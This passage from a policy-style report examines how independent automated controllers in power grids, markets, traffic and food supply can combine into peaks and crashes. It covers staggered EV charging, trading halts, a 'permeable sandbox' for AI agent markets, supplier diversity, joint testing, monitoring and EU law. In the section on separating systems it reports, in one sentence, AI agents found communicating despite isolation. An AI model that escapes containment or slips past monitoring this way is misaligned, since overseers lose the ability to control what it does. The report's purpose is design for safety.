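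In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested longer spreads on a model of a rural German network in winter, in which 30% of connections had an electric car and 30% had a heat pump.

| How the devices choose their time | Highest load on the local transformer, as a share of its rating |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38% |
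| All cars start at 18:00, or on arrival if later | 138% |
| Each car starts at its own random time between 14:00 and 22:00, or on arrival if later | 79% |
| Each car and heat pump minimises its own cost | 253% |
| One program schedules everything to keep the peak low | 38% |

Random start times alone brought the transformer back within its rating. The rise to 253% came partly from the heat pumps, which also moved their consumption into the cheapest hours. A grid fee that varied by time of day mostly moved the peak to the hours with the lowest fee, where it was still at least 90% as high. The central program did best, but it controlled every device and had complete information about future trips. A real one would have less information, and a fault in it could affect the whole street.

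Hein and colleagues used fixed electricity prices, as most such studies do. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that this assumption greatly exaggerates the problem. When millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price, which makes it cheaper for some of them to charge at another time. He simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that timed its charging by price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260%, adjusted for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices responded to charging, it rose by 5%.

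This is a serious objection, and it also applies to Krause's million consumers, whose prices were fixed too. But Hirth assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond, and he notes anecdotal evidence that they don't. Large peaks also returned in his simulations when one neighbourhood had a far higher share of electric cars than the country as a whole, because the national price hardly reflects demand in one street. His model works in whole hours, so it can't show whether thousands of chargers start in the same minute, and the random delay is still useful for preventing that.

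Many electric car drivers have tariffs with a fixed cheap period, which give them no reason to avoid times of high demand within it. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) used charging data from 96 British homes whose software followed such tariffs. In their network simulations, once 30% of homes had an electric car, a new peak at about 1 a.m. exceeded the evening peak. They propose paying charging companies to keep their total demand within a set range and spread it more evenly, but report no measurements of how well this works.

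There seem to be no published measurements of how much the British delay has helped the grid either. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) examined how manufacturers and customers responded. Most of the manufacturers and sellers interviewed found the rules difficult to follow, and one business had left the British market. In the second half of 2022, manufacturers reported that only 54% of new models had the delay, according to the UK Government's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation*. By early 2023, more than 90% of models on sale reportedly had the required features other than the security ones. Customers mostly ignored the smart functions and rarely overrode them, which suits a delay that applies by default.

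The same regulations may also create some of the crowding that the delay reduces. They require chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, and the later peak ends at 22:00. If many manufacturers set charging to start at 22:00, their chargers will all begin within the following ten minutes.

A random delay suits a device that follows a timetable, but it is riskier for a battery that corrects a live imbalance, because a late correction can make the imbalance worse. The Dutch operators proposed limiting how quickly volunteers' batteries could change their output. Unlike a delay, this limit would not have made the batteries act on older information.

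### Stopping

A trading halt gives people time to check prices and place new orders. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. Price bands apply to single shares. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began to reject trades too far from a share's recent average price, and to pause trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Such a band would have blocked most of the Flash Crash trades at a cent or at $100,000.

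The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Prices quickly became less volatile after trading resumed. However, the group consisted of exchanges, their industry regulator and trading firms, so some members were judging their own system. Prices might also have settled without a halt.

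A halt could also cause the fall it is meant to stop. Someone who fears being unable to sell for 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes work by the economist Hui Chen and colleagues, who predicted the effect with a model and then looked for it in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, trading increased and further falls became more likely. In January 2016, China introduced a halt at 5%. Trading stopped on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished the rule.

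Chen's measurements fit the magnet effect but don't prove it, because bad news can both bring the market close to a halt and make it volatile. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster near the threshold, but that it was difficult to tell what would have happened without a threshold. But WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts.

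Studies also disagree about what happens after trading is restricted. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in single shares helped traders work out a fair price but made prices more volatile once trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports a similar rise in volatility after the 2020 halts, along with more buying of the shares that had fallen most. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier evidence on daily price limits as controversial.

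The type of fall may explain some of the disagreement. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that, in a simulated market, halts and price limits were about equally good at containing a fall caused by mistaken orders if they used the same price range and time window. Such a fall doesn't reflect a change in what the shares are worth, so a pause lets buyers return. When shares really are worth less, a pause mostly postpones the fall and stops people with ordinary reasons to trade from trading. Chen recommends setting wide thresholds and giving more weight to signs that a market has stopped working than to the price alone.

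Halts also have to cover linked markets. In March 2020, staff at the exchange where E-mini stock-index futures trade learned of each share halt on a conference call and manually halted futures trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

Stopping automated systems is more dangerous on a power grid than in a market, because people keep using electricity during the pause. In Virginia and Spain, equipment that disconnected to protect itself was a large part of the problem. Each controller needs a safe way to stop, but if many stop together, something else has to take over their work.

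### Separating

Tomašev and colleagues propose separating markets of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete isolation would make the agents much less useful, so they favor a "permeable sandbox", in which operators define and monitor every route in or out. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check actions such as payments before they took effect. If agents began to act unusually fast or take over resources, automatic controls would first slow down the ones responsible and, if necessary, pause the whole market.

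No trial has yet shown that this design works. Tomašev and colleagues call its main difficulty the leakage problem. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every way they do so could also let harm out. They also warn that agents could overwhelm the people who check them. For example, a program that decides every 15 minutes whether each of 500 batteries should charge would make 48,000 decisions a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960 in an eight-hour shift, so checking them all would take 50 shifts a day. People could realistically check changes to the program's rules, but not every decision.

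Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did with the agents that METR found communicating in August 2026. And it can't separate systems that already share a road or a cable, because they have no gateway between them. The proposal therefore suits new general-purpose agents much better than the controllers now in use.

Connections have benefits too. Some links between Brummitt's simulated networks reduced large failures, and a charging program that could read the delivery schedule could avoid making the vans late. A one-way link is often enough, since the charging program needs to read departure times but not change them. With read-only access, a fault in the charging program could not corrupt the schedule, although a wrong departure time could still delay the vans.

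### Diversifying suppliers and models

Using several suppliers helps most when their errors are independent. The 100 demand forecasts from one model were wrong by 100 megawatts in total. Dividing them equally among *s* suppliers with independent errors reduces this to 100/√*s*, which is 71 megawatts with two suppliers and 50 with four.

Real errors are seldom unrelated. If *n* programs make errors of typical size 1 and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the total error is typically

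√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 programs and a correlation of only 0.25, that is 51 megawatts, about five times the figure for independent errors.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than chance would predict, because different people found the same parts of the problem hard. Language models show a similar pattern. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different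 companies.

A customer can't judge diversity by counting suppliers, because two trading programs from rival companies may use the same news feed. AFM lists correlated models and common data sources, as well as concentration, among the structural weaknesses of financial markets.

Diversity requires extra contracts and testing, and different rules can conflict, as they did for the language models that moved to opposite sides of the road for an ambulance. It also doesn't help when the problem comes from systems responding to the same price, since two different programs may both correctly identify the cheapest hour. Diversity did, however, weaken collusion in Keppo's simulated markets.

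### Testing together

Testing one battery alone can't show how seven will behave together, so a joint test includes all seven.

In 2019, exchanges prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% market fall, which had never happened under the current rules. While preparing, they discovered that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on one procedure and tested it successfully in September 2020. The MWCB Working Group wants important trading firms to join at least one test of the shorter halts each year.

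Testing financial firms often means testing people's decisions. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms took part in a system-wide exercise that the Bank of England completed in November 2024. The firms described how they would respond to a sudden market shock. The Bank then worked out the combined effect and asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks didn't intend to make.

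The 96 homes in the British charging trial were scattered across the country, so they could not overload any one transformer. Samende and colleagues fed the homes' charging data into a simulated grid for a single neighbourhood, where the new night-time peak appeared. The same method could work across sectors. A grid model could pass prices to real charging software, and a traffic model could receive the vans' departure times. Existing software such as HELICS, which American national laboratories developed for energy systems, can link such models.

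Controllers are hard to get for joint tests because companies don't want rivals to see their code, although they could supply sealed programs that accept inputs and return actions. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Thirty controllers form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so testers would have to start with those that share a signal or a physical resource. A joint test can still miss a problem if a sealed program is out of date or keeps learning after the test.

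### Watching

| Sector | What a monitor would track | Who holds most of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Queues, changes to signal timings, and how many drivers an app sends down each road | City traffic departments and navigation companies |
| Food | Orders compared with sales, and the cooling of cold stores | Retailers and their suppliers |
| Trading | Orders by firm, and how many firms stop quoting at once | Exchanges, trading firms and financial regulators |
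| Power | Voltage, how quickly swings in the imbalance fade, and how many devices switch in the same minute | Grid operators, and the companies that run batteries and chargers |

A monitor for all four sectors would need these records to have synchronized timestamps. It could then check whether a jump in the power price is regularly followed by late deliveries and longer queues. A repeated sequence would only be a reason to investigate, since a heatwave could cause all three.

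No public body appears to collect these records in one place. Laws usually give a regulator power over only one sector, retailers treat their orders as trade secrets, and data on home batteries can reveal when people are at home. A single database would also attract attackers. Even within one sector, combining data can be slow. In 2012, after its difficulties with the Flash Crash, the SEC required a common record of American share and option orders, which the industry took about a decade to complete.

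Grid operators can lack data about devices on their own network. According to National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging “REV”* (2022), the companies behind chargers had little or no duty to tell the operator how many there were, where they were or how they behaved, and the operator received no real-time data from them. If one manufacturer's charger malfunctioned and disturbed the grid, the cause would be "impossible to diagnose". The report recommends that planners prepare for "digital contingencies", such as the failure of a charging company's computers, as they already do for the loss of a power station.

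Data is of limited use if nobody can act on it. The AFM has asked whether supervisors need new powers for cases where interactions between trading models disrupt the market. Each firm might be following the rules, so supervisors would have no offender to take action against.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The high-risk list doesn't include share trading or food ordering. Software that only saves money on charging probably isn't a safety component. The Act also doesn't cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it wouldn't apply to the data centres' dip counters.

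High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, records and human oversight. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the start of these requirements for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. After that, suppliers must monitor their systems in use and, "where relevant", analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This comes close to a duty to assess interaction, but it applies to each supplier separately, starts only after the product is in use, and gives the supplier no right to another company's data.

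Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, exchanges and other financial firms to test their computer systems, report serious incidents and consider whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier. It also lets European regulators oversee the suppliers that matter most to the sector. The law addresses shared suppliers well, but it doesn't require a firm to test how its trading programs behave alongside a rival's. Separate EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to check that their own programs won't contribute to disorderly markets.

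The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires organisations that provide essential services, including in energy, transport and food distribution, to assess how far they depend on other sectors and how far other sectors depend on them. EU governments had until July 2026 to identify these organisations, and each organisation must complete its assessment within nine months of being notified. The directive exempts banks and exchanges from the assessment requirement. A food warehouse's assessment might record that it needs electricity, but the warehouse doesn't have to work out how its cooling software affects the grid when the electricity price jumps.

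In North America, grid planners must study how a new power station, line or large electricity user would affect reliability before it connects. These studies cover equipment with different owners, but only within the power sector, and they failed to predict the data-centre losses. Grid companies may decline the actions in NERC's alert of May 2026, and the first mandatory standards for large computing loads were still in preparation in early December.

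None of these laws requires the owners of a charging program, a traffic-signal system and a trading program to assess what the three do together.

### A check before connecting a new controller

A grid operator can do a useful check without seeing anyone's code. Suppose a company wants to connect 20,000 home batteries, which together can deliver 100 megawatts and store 200 megawatt-hours. Its software would correct 20% of the imbalance that the operator publishes every minute. The operator estimates from how past disturbances faded that others who respond voluntarily already correct 25%.

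| Question | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals does it read? | The published imbalance, which the existing volunteers also read | Count its response together with theirs |
| How old is the information when the batteries act? | Two minutes at publication, plus one minute for the company's software | Use three minutes |
| How much does it add to the total response? | 20%, which brings the total to 45% | Reduce it to 10% |
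| What happens if the signal disappears? | The batteries repeat their last command | Require them to return slowly to zero |

With information two minutes old, the stability limit for delayed corrections is 61.8%, and the fleet would pass easily. At three minutes the limit is 44.5%, just below the proposed total. The existing volunteers may be faster, but the operator can safely assume that every controller is as slow as the slowest, because in that model a total that passes on this assumption also passes with the real mixture of delays. A total that fails may still be stable, so the company could ask for a detailed simulation instead of accepting a smaller share. A trial with a tenth of the batteries would not show whether the full fleet is stable, because it would raise the total only to 27%.

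If the fleet corrects 10% of a 300-megawatt shortage, it supplies 30 megawatts. If the signal then disappears, batteries that repeat their last command could continue for more than six hours, long after the shortage has ended. If they all stopped at once, the grid would lose 30 megawatts. Reducing their output to zero over ten minutes would limit the change to 3 megawatts a minute. When the signal returns, the batteries should also resume gradually, so that they don't all act on the first new figure.

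The operator would have to repeat the check for the next company, which would start from a total of 35% instead of 25%.
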